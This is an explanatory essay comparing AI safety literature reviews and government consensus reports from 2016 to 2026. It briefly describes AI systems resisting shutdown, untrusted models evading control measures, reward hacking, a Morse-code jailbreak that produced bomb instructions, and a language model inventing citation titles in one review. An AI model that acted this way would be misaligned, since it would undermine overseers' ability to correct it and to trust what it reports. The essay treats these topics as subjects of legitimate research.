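# From community literature reviews to government consensus reports on AI safety research

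## What field reviews do and how to compare them

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It ranges widely, from proving theorems about idealised agents to testing whether a chatbot will help a person build a weapon. Few people can follow all of it, so donors, ministers and new researchers rely on field reviews, which survey what a whole research field is doing or should do.

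Four series of field reviews appeared between 2016 and 2026. Two are volunteer reviews, meaning that individuals started them on their own initiative, even if someone later paid for the work. A writer known as Larks reviewed each year's work for donors from 2016 to 2021, and a small team began its "shallow reviews" in 2023. The other two are institutional documents, which governments or public bodies commissioned, convened or published. One is an international scientific report, with editions from 2024 to 2026, and the other is a set of research priorities from expert meetings in Singapore in 2025 and 2026.

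Two surveys of the same field can give readers different ideas of what is central to it. Arb Research, the group behind the shallow reviews, left security and resilience out of its 2025 edition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) devotes one of its four main parts to societal resilience. The difference may come from who wrote the two documents, when and for what purpose they wrote, or where they drew the boundaries of the field.

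### The field and its agendas

That edge is disputed. Arb Research defines AI safety as technical work meant to prevent future systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. A criminal who gets a model to write malware intends the effect, so the case falls outside Arb's narrower definition but within the report's wider one.

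In AI safety, a research agenda is a line of work with a shared problem and a shared idea of how solving it would make AI safer. The broadest is alignment, which means making a system's behaviour and goals match what its developers or users intend. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a common failure in which a chatbot trained to say things that users approve of learns to pander to their opinions. Scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals current models have, if any, so most alignment research in practice concerns only behaviour.

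Agent foundations is the mathematical and conceptual study of idealised agents, meant to clarify what a safe advanced agent would be. One of its problems, embedded agency, is how an agent should make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. Corrigibility is a narrower topic, concerned with systems that let authorised people correct them or shut them down without resistance. According to the website of Arb Research's survey, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), corrigibility is hard to achieve because an agent that pursues a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or modification. For example, a program with the goal of finishing a calculation by morning is more likely to succeed if nobody can switch it off overnight.

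Interpretability studies what happens inside a trained model and why it behaves as it does. Nanda's *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, an old draft he has marked as out of date, cites researchers who worked out from an image network's parameters the algorithm it uses to detect curves. A less ambitious strand, listed as "pragmatic interpretability" in the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, looks for hidden goals with light tools such as probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

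Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for people or weaker AI systems to supervise more capable ones. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge who may know less than either. According to Nanda, this depends on two assumptions, that the debaters are evenly matched and that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. If both hold, the winner should be the one giving the true answer, even when the judge could not have found it alone.

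AI control is the study of whether people can get useful work from a model, and prevent sabotage, even if the model is misaligned and trying to get around its safety measures. For example, a developer might have a strong, untrusted model write code, a weaker, trusted model score each piece for suspicion, and a human review the most suspicious pieces. Both Singapore documents use "control" much more broadly, to cover all monitoring and intervention after a system exists. An agenda can therefore seem larger in one document than in another only because the documents define the term differently.

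An evaluation is a test of what a model can do (its capabilities) or what it tends to do (its propensities). These can differ, since a model may be able to write working malware but refuse nearly every request for it. In an uplift study, for example, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with only the internet, and the difference in their results measures how much the model adds. Evaluations miss some problems. Tegmark and colleagues mention a system that gave out bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw that was discovered only after its release.

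A safeguard is a technical measure that prevents or limits harmful use or behaviour of a model. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives classifiers and monitors as examples; a classifier might read every prompt and block requests for help making a nerve agent. Many such measures fail on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. A user who runs the model privately can leave out the classifier and retrain the model until it stops refusing. Some researchers therefore filter dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Casper and Mindermann rate such filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

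Finally, societal resilience is the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand and recover from harm done with or by AI. Much of this work happens outside the model. Casper and Mindermann want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and defenders to be able to patch software vulnerabilities faster. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a news summary of the 2026 international report, includes tools that detect AI-generated content among its examples.

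The boundaries between these agendas are unclear, as Nanda warned of his own categories. Tegmark and colleagues point out that an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons could go under different headings, depending on whether one counts the filter as part of the system. The classification of machine unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, varies even more. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, puts it under interpretability. Arb Research puts it under "black-box safety", and Casper and Mindermann put it under the design and implementation of systems. Anyone tracing an agenda across documents therefore has to look for the work itself rather than its label.

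### Reviews, evidence assessments and priority lists

Surveys of research also differ in the questions they address. In *Clarifying differences between review designs and methods*, Gough, Thomas and Oliver (2012) doubted that any fixed typology of systematic reviews would hold, because the dimensions along which reviews vary overlap. They proposed describing those dimensions instead, beginning with aims. For the documents on AI safety, a division by aims alone works well enough.

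A review, in the narrow sense, is a record of what researchers are doing. The most similar kind of review in medicine is the scoping review, which, according to *Systematic reviews and other types of synthesis*, establishes what research is available and what it focuses on. Arb Research takes a similar approach, describing one section of its 2025 survey as a "bottom-up set of things people happen to be doing".

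An evidence assessment sets out what is known and how firmly. Bengio and colleagues synthesise research on the capabilities and risks of AI and on ways to manage those risks, but make no specific policy recommendations. They write for policymakers who face what they call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

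A priority list sets out what researchers should do next. Casper and Mindermann describe the Singapore Consensus as an "agenda-focused complement" to the international report and hope it will inform research funding.

Reviews, assessments and priority lists can treat the same research agenda quite differently. For safeguards on open-weight models, a reviewer wants to know who works on them and what they have published, an assessor wants to know whether the safeguards survive retraining, and someone setting priorities wants to know whether funders should pay for more work. An agenda with three researchers and no results yet gets a line in a review and hardly more in an assessment, but it may top a priority list because so little work has been done on it.

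Real documents mix the three types, and each name describes what a document mainly does. Arb Research goes beyond recording what people do by attaching to many entries a "theory of change", a short account of how the work is supposed to help. Casper and Mindermann report recent incidents and test results before they recommend anything.

### Five measures of prominence

Prominence is how much emphasis a document places on an agenda. There are at least five ways to measure it, and none of them measures the agenda's merit.

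The crudest way to compare reviews is to check whether each one includes a given research agenda. An omission is easy to misread, though, because authors may leave out work they think is important. Arb Research, for example, says it ignores "a lot of relevant work", including work on policy and misuse.

Heading level is a finer measure. The 2025 Singapore document covered societal resilience in a subsection of the part on control. In 2026 it became a separate part, a change Casper and Mindermann say they made to stress its growing importance. Such explanations are rare. In the 2025 taxonomy attempt, scalable oversight has a numbered heading, while corrigibility is one item in a list of example topics under a different heading. This difference may reflect a judgement about importance, or only a view of which topics belong under others.

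Share means the proportion of a document's entries or words that an agenda takes up, and it depends heavily on the unit counted. In the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, tests of general capability, of autonomy and of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction have one entry each, but those entries contain 34, 13 and 6 papers respectively. Length can also reflect how well an author knows a topic. The taxonomy's author warns that the detail on a topic is "mostly a signal of my familiarity".

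An agenda's position in the running order is the weakest of the five. Casper and Mindermann put societal resilience last of their four parts, even though they present its promotion as a key update. Their parts run from assessing a system to building it, controlling it and coping with its failures, so a late position has little to do with rank.

Explicit priority, where authors say outright that some work matters more or is more urgent, is the most direct measure but also the least evenly available. Casper and Mindermann describe research priorities as critical in light of the past year, whereas there may be no reason to rank research at all in an evidence assessment.

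An invented case shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose a review has 40 entries in four parts and treats two agendas as follows.

| Measure | Interpretability | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Yes | Yes |
| Heading level | Subheading in a part on understanding models | A part of its own |
| Share of entries | 12 of 40 (30%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Position | Third part | Opening part |
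| Explicit priority | None | "Most urgent" in the summary |

Interpretability has six times corrigibility's share of the entries, but corrigibility leads by heading, position and stated priority. If the next edition merged the twelve interpretability entries into three broader ones and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 40 to 31 and interpretability's share from 30 per cent to just under 10 per cent, even though no researcher had stopped working on it. A difference between two documents is more reliable when several measures show it.

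### What authorship includes

Medicine offers some evidence that who writes a review can affect its conclusions. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Of 22 reviews by authors with financial ties to the food industry, 18 reached favourable conclusions, compared with 4 of 9 by authors without such ties. Competitor industries had funded all four unfavourable reviews by authors with ties. Five reviews reached favourable conclusions from unfavourable results. All five had authors with ties, but industry had sponsored none of them. The numbers are small, and a survey of a research field has no single yes-or-no conclusion to bias. Still, the last finding suggests that a review's authorship should be considered separately from its funding.

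Authorship of a review includes both selecting what goes in and drafting the text. On selection, the 2023 *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* concedes that "even a linkdump is plenty subjective". On drafting, the institutional documents share some of their writers. Casper was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus and belonged to the writing group of that year's international report, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no writers in common.

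Reviews also differ in who can object and when. Bengio and colleagues sent drafts to outside experts and to a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, but kept full discretion over the content. Arb Research invites corrections in the comments after publication.

Reviews can also be compared by who paid for them. Arb Research names the grant-maker Coefficient Giving as its funder. The survey lists both Coefficient Giving and the UK's AI Security Institute among the funders of work on unlearning, and the institute also supplied part of the secretariat for the international report. Both bodies had a stake in the field they helped to describe, though this doesn't show bias.

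The last part is the intended reader. Arb Research wants to help new researchers find their options and people to talk to, while Bengio and colleagues write for governments. A section that helps one of these readers may be useless to the other.

A review team can keep some of these roles apart. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, a review by the medical network Cochrane, covers studies written by six of its own authors. Those six took no part in deciding whether to include their studies or in judging the studies' risk of bias. The review also includes industry-funded studies, and its conclusions did not change when the team removed them as a test. The only safeguard in the 2025 taxonomy attempt is its author's admission that he is probably biased towards the areas he knows best. Arb Research has the opposite problem, because its team members are specialists in almost none of what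 they cover and spent about two hours on each entry.

### Date, purpose and scope

Three other factors vary along with authorship and could produce the same differences. In statistics such factors are known as confounders.

The most obvious difference between the two groups is date. The volunteer series begin in 2016 and the institutional ones only in 2024, so some of the contrast between them reflects changes in research and in the world over time. Casper and Mindermann attribute the greater prominence of societal resilience to a year of growing misuse and malfunction, which volunteers writing in 2026 might have noticed too.

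Purpose distinguishes reviews, assessments and priority lists from one another. A volunteer writing to advise governments might well produce something closer to a government report than to another volunteer's index of papers.

A review's scope is the range of topics it sets out to cover. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. The Singapore documents exclude research on AI policy. A research agenda outside a review's scope scores zero on every measure, regardless of the authors' opinion of it.

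Scope and purpose are awkward confounders because authors often choose them. If a team chooses to leave resilience out of its definition of safety, correcting for scope would remove some of the author influence being studied. A group working under a government mandate has less of that freedom, so the mandate may explain more of the text than its writers do.

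## 2016 to 2021: one volunteer reviews the field for donors

Larks, who worked in finance, wrote the earliest of the four series alone. It began in December 2016, when he posted a comparison of charities working on AI risk to help donors choose between them. He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He had found evaluations of single organisations but none that compared them. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had reviewed one research group at length and given it $500,000, but the write-up did not cover whether the money would achieve more elsewhere.

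Larks modelled his reviews on GiveWell, which compares global health charities by how much good a donation does, and on securities analysts, who study companies for investors. GiveWell can count extra years of life and analysts can count profits, but nobody can measure how much a paper on logic lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so Larks had to rely on judgement. Each year he assessed what every organisation had produced, compared it with its budget, and asked whether the organisation needed more money.

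### From papers to a donation

Larks judged organisations mainly by their papers. Papers were easier to assess than conferences or publicity, and he believed the field would advance by convincing AI researchers, who respond to good technical work. When a reader asked in 2018 how he kept up, he said he used organisations' websites, the reference lists of recent papers, Google Scholar's list of papers citing an influential one, a weekly newsletter and links he came across on social media. He also asked the organisations what he had missed. Because the reviews came out in December, he counted each year from December to November.

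For each paper, Larks considered what it added and whether somebody else would have written it anyway. He called the second test replaceability, and it favoured the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group doing mathematical work on agent foundations. Hardly anyone outside MIRI did such work, so its donors were probably funding research that would not otherwise exist. For the same reason, he thought MIRI was possibly making a mistake in 2016 when it announced a move towards machine learning, where mainstream researchers could do the work. He took the technical content largely on trust, generally did not check proofs, and admitted that he hadn't really followed the maths in one MIRI paper.

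Many papers had authors at several organisations, so he needed a rule for dividing credit. In 2016 he assumed that the first author had done most of the work. If an author belonged to both a university and a group working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), he credited the group. By 2021 he listed each paper under its first author's organisation and only mentioned the other organisations.

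Then came money. Organisations told Larks their budgets and reserves, some much more openly than others. In 2018 he put the figures through one formula so that he could compare them:

years of reserves = (cash + grants) ÷ (next year's budget − annual funding already committed)

AI Impacts, a small group that studies how fast AI may advance, had just over $400,000 and planned to spend about $360,000 in 2019, so its money would last a little more than a year. At its 2018 spending of about $90,000, the same money would have lasted more than four years. Larks used the time a group's money would last as a rough measure of how urgently it needed funding, but a low figure could just as well mean that the group had ambitious plans.

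Unpublished research was harder to judge. Larks accepted that researchers might have to keep some findings secret because they could help people build dangerous systems, but a donor cannot tell a group with valuable secrets from one that has produced nothing. Some public work was also too informal for him. In 2017 MIRI pointed him to a set of mathematical posts on its research forum as one of its main achievements of the year, and he decided to wait until the authors had written them up as papers. He conceded that anyone who counted the posts would think MIRI much more productive.

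Organisations could see drafts of their sections before publication, as ten did in 2018, and could ask to be left out. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) asked to be left out in 2017, and Larks only praised two of its papers and said he regretted that he could not say more. In 2018, after publication, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative asked him to delete its section. He complied "reluctantly" and withdrew any suggestion that it might be a good place to give. An organisation's absence from the series may therefore reflect its own wishes rather than the quality of its work.

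Larks had no scoring system for the final choice. In the 2017 edition he wrote that he had again "failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and had subjectively weighed productivity against resources. He printed his decision in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places through the alphabet, so that readers could reach their own view before decoding his.

### Six editions

The first edition covered fourteen organisations, several of them in only a few sentences. Larks listed five pieces of work as the most valuable of 2016. Two came from MIRI, and a third was partly MIRI's. The fourth was a collaboration between FHI and the company DeepMind, and the fifth came from outside the organisations under review. He was more confident that FHI's work would prove useful, since AI might develop in a way that made MIRI's theory irrelevant, but he thought MIRI's work was harder to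 replace. He decided to give somewhat more to MIRI than to FHI, and a smaller amount to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). GCRI studied many kinds of disaster and spent about $170,000 that year, a tenth of what MIRI spent.

Larks's job left him less time in 2017, and his review gave only six organisations their own sections. MIRI had published nothing to match its main paper of 2016, which used an imaginary betting market to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Larks had already given MIRI credit for that paper in 2016 and refused to do so again. He described MIRI's work as a "long-shot bet" on its particular view of how AI would develop, though he still thought the group basically irreplaceable. He donated significant sums to MIRI and GCRI and a much smaller one to AI Impacts.

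In 2018 Larks widened the review to eighteen organisations, adding sections on DeepMind and Google Brain and a full one on OpenAI. His judgement changed most on MIRI, which had announced in November that it would keep most of its results internal by default. He had donated to MIRI for many years but felt he could not do so in good faith without seeing its work. He gave to GCRI again and, for the first time, to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. He also planned to start rewarding individual researchers for useful work they had already done, whereas in 2016 he had argued for funding organisations because that kept them accountable.

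In *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks repeated the aim and the comparisons with GiveWell and the securities analyst almost word for word. The 2020 edition followed the same plan. Rohin Shah, who wrote the weekly newsletter Larks relied on, said the 2020 edition starkly demonstrated how much work the newsletter had not covered. Another reader, in *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, admired the volume of the work. A participant in the discussion there said he seldom learned much from write-ups on strategy but often did from technical ones. Larks had come to a similar view by 2018, when he said he gave strategic pieces less weight than before because fewer of them changed his mind.

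By 2021 Larks wanted the review to leave someone who had ignored the field all year about as well prepared to donate as they could be without interviewing researchers. That year's edition began with FHI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had just separated from FHI. Each of the first three editions had begun with MIRI. FHI could not share its finances because the university had stopped it from raising funds. Larks did not know why, and warned that this made it very difficult to vet the institute.

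By 2021 his own independence had also become harder to check. In 2016 he had criticised Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI because of personal ties between the analysts and their subjects, some of whom shared a house. He disclosed only a past internship at MIRI, a job application to FHI and friends at many of the groups that year. In 2021 he reported a large number of conflicts of interest and said that another ethical duty prevented him from naming some of them. He wrote that readers should assume he might have a conflict with any organisation in the review.

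Because Larks wrote the reviews alone, his convictions also directly affected what got attention. He believed that useful regulation needed the agreement of leading AI researchers, that campaigning for it would alienate them, and that policy outreach to the general public probably did more harm than good. He set aside work on driverless cars, unemployment and bias unless it was also relevant to much more capable future systems. When 26 researchers published a long report on the malicious use of AI in 2018, he valued it mainly for the credibility it might bring, because it hardly discussed existential risk and he doubted that politicians could help. He later warmed to some policy work, and in 2021 he praised a paper that urged the British government to appoint a chief risk officer and keep AI away from the control of nuclear weapons.

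### The 2018 edition in numbers

The 2018 edition describes about 90 works in at least a sentence each, 73 of them under the name of an organisation. More than half of those 73 belong to the five groups below, which include the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

| Organisation | Works described | Annual budget | Reserves | Larks's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 4 | $4.8 million (2019) | About 1.5 years | No gift, because of secrecy |
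| FHI | 9 | Not given; $13.4 million grant over three years | Not given | No gift announced |
| CHAI | 10 | About $3 million (2019) | About 2 years | Gift |
| CSER | 8 | About $1 million | About 1.25 years | No gift announced |
| GCRI | 9 | $140,000 spent in 2018; about $500,000 a year planned | About $280,000 in hand | Gift |

MIRI's prominence depends on the measure used. It comes first but has the fewest works of the five. Its section is long, but Larks spent roughly 550 words of it on the secrecy policy and only about 310 on the four publications, so a word count would overstate the coverage of MIRI's research.

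Larks thought GCRI compared well with CSER because it had produced a similar amount on far less money. He did not calculate a ratio, but CSER's eight works cost about $125,000 each and GCRI's nine cost less than $16,000 each, an eightfold difference. After Larks published his review, CSER's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, listed 14 more publications from the same period. Counting all of them reduces CSER's cost per work to about $45,000 and the difference to less than threefold. Some of the 14 were about waterbirds, farming or invasive species, so a donor focused on AI might reasonably ignore them. The same donor would also have to discount much of GCRI's list, since only three of its nine works were mainly about AI and most of the others dealt with subjects such as asteroids and nuclear war.

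Larks's donations also did not follow his ratings of individual papers. He called seven papers excellent in 2018, but none came from CHAI or GCRI, where he sent his money. Two were from OpenAI and one from DeepMind, and he advised against donating to either company because a small gift would make no difference to it. Readers who saw only his decoded conclusion would have learned where an extra dollar might help without learning which research he admired most.

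### Agendas without a heading

Grouping research by organisation makes sense for donors, who give to organisations, but it makes research agendas hard to see. At least seven works in the 2018 edition concern scalable oversight. Three are listed under OpenAI, including the original paper on debate, and one each under DeepMind, MIRI and Ought, a San Francisco non-profit that was testing whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones. The seventh is in a list of unattached papers at the end. There are nearly as many of these works as there are in CSER's whole list, but no heading groups them as a line of research.

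Work from outside the usual groups could end up in an appendix even when Larks rated it highly. He called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, "arguably the best paper" of 2016. It described practical problems such as reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Larks discussed it under "Other Papers" because it belonged to no organisation under review. Some joint work by FHI and the Global Priorities Project, a small policy group at Oxford, got twice the space because he printed the same paragraph about it under both names.

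Whether an agenda appeared at all could also depend on its affiliation. In 2021 a reader asked why neither of the last two editions had mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. MIRI had named it among its most interesting public work of 2020. Larks agreed that it seemed to be affiliated with MIRI and said he might add it later. When another reader asked in 2018 why he had left out *Distill*, a journal known for its work on interpretability, he replied that this was not really his field. He had also run out of time, especially for work that did not come from organisations that took donations.

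Larks knew about the problem, and in 2021 he tagged each paper with a subject, such as forecasting or game theory, so that readers could find related work across the organisations. He chose the tags informally and warned that a paper might fit several. He also referred readers with technical interests to other surveys, and recommended one of them partly because it was organised by topic.

Shah had already tried that arrangement in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*. He offered a summary of about 1,600 words and a full version of about 8,300, and concentrated on articles with some conceptual insight. *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review*, a forum post that reproduces the summary, begins with the traditional argument for worrying about AI, which is that a system that pursues goals will optimise so hard that it produces extreme outcomes, which ordinary engineering cannot handle. Readers can follow an argument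 like this without knowing who employs the people making it, but a donor would have to trace the topics back to the organisations.

Shah wrote that he had barely covered interpretability or adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), mainly because he had not been following those fields. Larks had given much the same reason for omitting *Distill*. The two reviewers had different purposes and used different units, but both gave interpretability little space. In both cases, what the reviewer happened to know explains this better than how he organised the material.

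### Corrections in the comments

Larks had no formal reviewers beyond a few friends and the organisations themselves, but anyone could comment after publication. The simplest comments corrected facts. In 2017 he wrote that Dario Amodei worked at DeepMind, and a reader pointed out that Amodei worked at OpenAI. In 2021 he credited Open Philanthropy, instead of OpenAI, with co-writing a paper. These errors mattered more than usual because the review sorted research by employer, and he corrected both.

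Larks changed one criterion in response to other comments. He had been sceptical of charities that wanted more than a year's reserves. In 2018 a reader objected that a group with twelve months' reserves and one fundraising drive a year would come close to bankruptcy every year. Larks first defended the rule, arguing that a group with a year's money in December could survive until the next December. He then decided the rule was unfair because it made him a donor of last resort who relied on others to give first, and he accepted that eighteen months might be more reasonable.

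Readers also supplied expertise that Larks lacked. In a 2017 paper, Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, showed that if two people with different beliefs share an AI system, an efficient agreement makes the system favour whichever of them predicts events better. Larks found this close to absurd, since nobody would want an AI to ignore them for having been wrong. A commenter explained it as a bet. Suppose Alice believes that a nearby star has more than ten planets and Bob believes it has fewer. Both will accept a system that serves whoever is right, because each expects to be right.

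In the best-known exchange of 2021, a co-founder of Ought replied to Larks to clarify how Elicit, Ought's AI research assistant, related to alignment. The co-founder gave two reasons it was relevant. First, Ought was using Elicit to test how far developers could break a large task into small steps, which might be a safer way to train powerful systems than rewarding only the final result. Second, Elicit might make AI more useful for research and policy, where success is hard to measure, so that those fields did not fall behind uses such as persuasion. Both points were the co-founder's hopes for Ought's own product, and they gave donors more to consider but did not prove Larks wrong.

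Comments were an uneven check because they depended on who chose to comment. An organisation whose staff read the forum could add to its own list of publications within days, as CSER's staff did. Some corrections never reached the main text. In 2021 Larks wrote that the team behind a test of truthfulness had used the language model GPT-3 to judge answers. A team member replied that all the paper's results rested on human judgement and that the model was only a fairly reliable substitute under certain conditions. Larks's sentence stayed the same, so only people who read the comments would have seen the reply.

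### Readers, donors and the end of the series

The Effective Altruism Forum gave the 2018 review a prize, and the philanthropy website Giving Compass published an extract from the 2017 conclusion. A moderator who promoted the 2021 edition on the forum LessWrong repeated the praise of a colleague, who had used the series for reference several times and called it one of the most comprehensive bibliographies of alignment research. Longterm Wiki's *2021 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, a catalogue entry for the last edition, describes it as both guidance for charitable giving and a snapshot of the field.

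There is much less evidence that the reviews influenced donations. When asked in 2017 whether Larks should start a year-round blog, one reader said it would affect his donations less than the annual posts did, which implies that the posts had some effect. Another reader gave to GCRI in 2016 and to MIRI in 2017, matching Larks's choices, but said he chose MIRI because of his own good experience working there. Adam Gleave, who had won the right to allocate a pool of donors' money in 2017, supported GCRI and AI Impacts, two of the three groups Larks chose that year. Larks attributed the GCRI grant to Gleave's admiration for its work on nuclear war.

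Small donors also mattered less as the field grew. Larks observed in 2018 that the growth in both funding and researchers made it increasingly hard for individual donors to choose where to give. Some of the work he most admired now came from companies that did not need their donations.

A reader asked for a 2022 edition, but Larks stopped after six. In the last one, he had apologised for cutting corners because of his job, other projects, "the miracle of life" and computer games. He was explaining gaps in that year's coverage, so these reasons are at most a hint of why he stopped. When volunteers resumed the work in 2023, they worked as a team and listed research agendas instead of organisations.

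## 2022 to 2025: volunteer teams list research agendas

Thomas Larsen spent part of 2022 in SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. He could not find a good account of who was doing what in technical alignment and why, so he wrote one with a co-author, Eli. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022) summarised 24 groups and projects in a table and then discussed each one. They spent about 75 hours on the document, and Larsen wrote about 85 per cent of it.

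Most rows covered organisations or university labs, as in Larks's reviews, but the pair were not advising donors. For each group, they gave the problem it was working on, its approach and its size. They also explained the motivation for the work and added at least one author's opinion.

Their entry on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), for example, begins with a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. One AI system, the predictor, forecasts events and acts on its forecasts, and researchers train a second system, the reporter, to tell them what the predictor believes. If they train the reporter on answers that humans have labelled, it may learn to say whatever a human would believe, because a human is simpler to model than the predictor. A working reporter would let researchers find deceptive plans inside the predictor and train against them. Larsen thought this was one of the most promising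 approaches in the field but was not sure a solution exists even in theory. He also warned that training against the reporter's findings would push the predictor towards whatever the reporter fails to detect.

Larsen's opinions depended on his forecasts, which he often stated as numbers. He thought it about 95 per cent likely that deep learning, the method behind current systems, would scale up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. His median estimate was that AGI would arrive in about ten years. He therefore gave infra-Bayesianism, the theory that Larks had left out of his last two editions, less than a 10 per cent chance of connecting with deep learning in time. He also called it by far the most promising direction if a solution requires a formal understanding of AI systems, and said he would be much more optimistic given more time. Eli's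 median was 25 to 30 years, so a reader who shared Eli's forecast could accept Larsen's reasoning and still rate the theory more highly than he did.

Sorting the research by organisation was already awkward. The entry on MIRI had to cover five separate directions, from mathematical theory to a dataset of stories in which characters think out loud. Thomas and Eli wrote that no single agenda described the work of DeepMind's alignment team. Some rows of the table were lines of work instead of groups. One was "externalized reasoning oversight", which means getting a model to reason in plain language so that an overseer can check it. This amounted to about one person's summer project but had its own row, as did DeepMind, which had 20 to 25 people working on alignment.

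The pair expected mistakes and hoped readers would correct them. People from DeepMind, the Center for AI Safety and the Center on Long-Term Risk did so in the comments, and the pair revised those entries. They copied the description of FAR, a new group that supported other people's research ideas, from a comment by one of its board members. This probably made the entry more accurate, but it meant the group had described itself.

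### Three editions of the shallow review

In November 2023 two forum users, technicalities (who gives his first name as Gavin) and Stag, published the first shallow review. Gavin wrote that the active agendas had changed completely in his five years in the field. The two argued that nobody can improve how a field divides its people and money without knowing the current division, and that existing maps were too old to help. Unlike Larks, they were not mainly trying to direct donations. Their introduction ended with "See you in 5 years", but they published the next review thirteen months later.

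| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Two forum users | Five, including the first two | A team at Arb Research |
| Funding | None | Individual donors, with a top-up from Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |
| Time per entry | Not given | About one hour | About two hours |
| Links | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |

The volunteer teams searched more systematically each time. In 2023 Gavin included any agenda he had heard of if at least one person had worked on it recently. He said the list was probably a couple of months behind. He did not look for academics who described their work in other terms. He had planned to cover only alignment until people pointed out that this would exclude most of the field, including evaluations and the less ambitious kinds of interpretability.

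*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) started from the previous year's list. The team collected every post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and read the top 100 by votes and novelty. They also searched machine-learning conferences and arXiv, the main public archive for papers in the field, to find researchers who did not post on the forums. They included work that seemed relevant to them, a rule they called "vibes".

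The team moved agendas they knew to be inactive to a list called the graveyard. By 2024 it included FHI and MIRI's agent foundations programme. FHI had been the first organisation covered in Larks's last edition, and MIRI the first in his first three, but MIRI now worked on governance, which was outside the review's scope. A list of organisations would have dropped both groups, and perhaps agent foundations too. The next edition still had an entry on the subject, with ten recent works.

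Arb Research published the 2025 edition in December 2025 and described its search as covering every arXiv paper on alignment. In practice, this meant every paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" (a term some academics use instead of alignment) in its title or abstract, plus all papers by about 120 safety researchers. The team also went through all Alignment Forum posts and all LessWrong posts tagged "AI". The search was much broader than in earlier years, but it could still miss a relevant paper by someone outside the 120 who used none of the three terms in the title or abstract.

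Arb Research collected about 3,300 candidate links. In one place it says about 800 made it into the review, and in another it says about 700. The counts beside the review's headings add up to 826, but a paper can appear under more than one heading, so the number of distinct works is probably lower.

The rise from 300 links to 800 is also a poor guide to the growth of the field. The team put that growth at around 20 per cent a year, which would have turned 300 links into about 360. Most of the increase must then have come from the other cause they mention, that they "looked harder".

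### Who paid, and whether "volunteer" still fits

Gavin wrote the 2023 edition without funding, although he had applied for a grant. He disclosed that he often worked with two groups in the field and had worked with a third. In 2024, donors on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, funded the review, with additional money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, funded the 2025 edition.

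By then the authors were paid, but the series still counts as a volunteer review as defined here because no government or public body commissioned it. Its main funder also paid for much of the work it covered. The 2024 edition lists Open Philanthropy as a funder of FAR, the Center for AI Safety and the evaluation group Apollo Research, among many others. The reviews do not recommend where to donate, so a funder had less to gain from influencing them than from influencing Larks.

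### Language models and an invented critique

For the 2025 search, Arb Research used a program to gather candidate links and a language model to remove those that looked irrelevant and assign the rest to agendas. The team found that this left systematic gaps, so they went through the filtered links by hand, reclassified them and added many more. They also asked a model to revise the classification to fit the papers, but did not think the results were good enough to use. They say they gave the models one simple task at a time and watched the output closely.

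That supervision failed at least once. After publication, someone from AE Studio, a company whose research agenda the review covers, reported that all three of the company's listed works had the wrong titles. The links led to real work, but a language model seemed to have generated the titles. The entry also cited a critique that did not exist, with a placeholder instead of a web address. The commenter did not know how many other entries had the same problem. When another reader asked how much of the review AI had written, the team replied that they had written all of it themselves and pointed to their account of how they had used models. That account mentions using them for final formatting, which may have introduced the false titles.

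Before publication, the team asked ten friends to review the draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise. Those they thank include Stephen Casper, who was later a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. So at least one expert contributed to both the volunteer and institutional documents, although reviewing a draft carries much less influence than writing one.

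### What an entry contains

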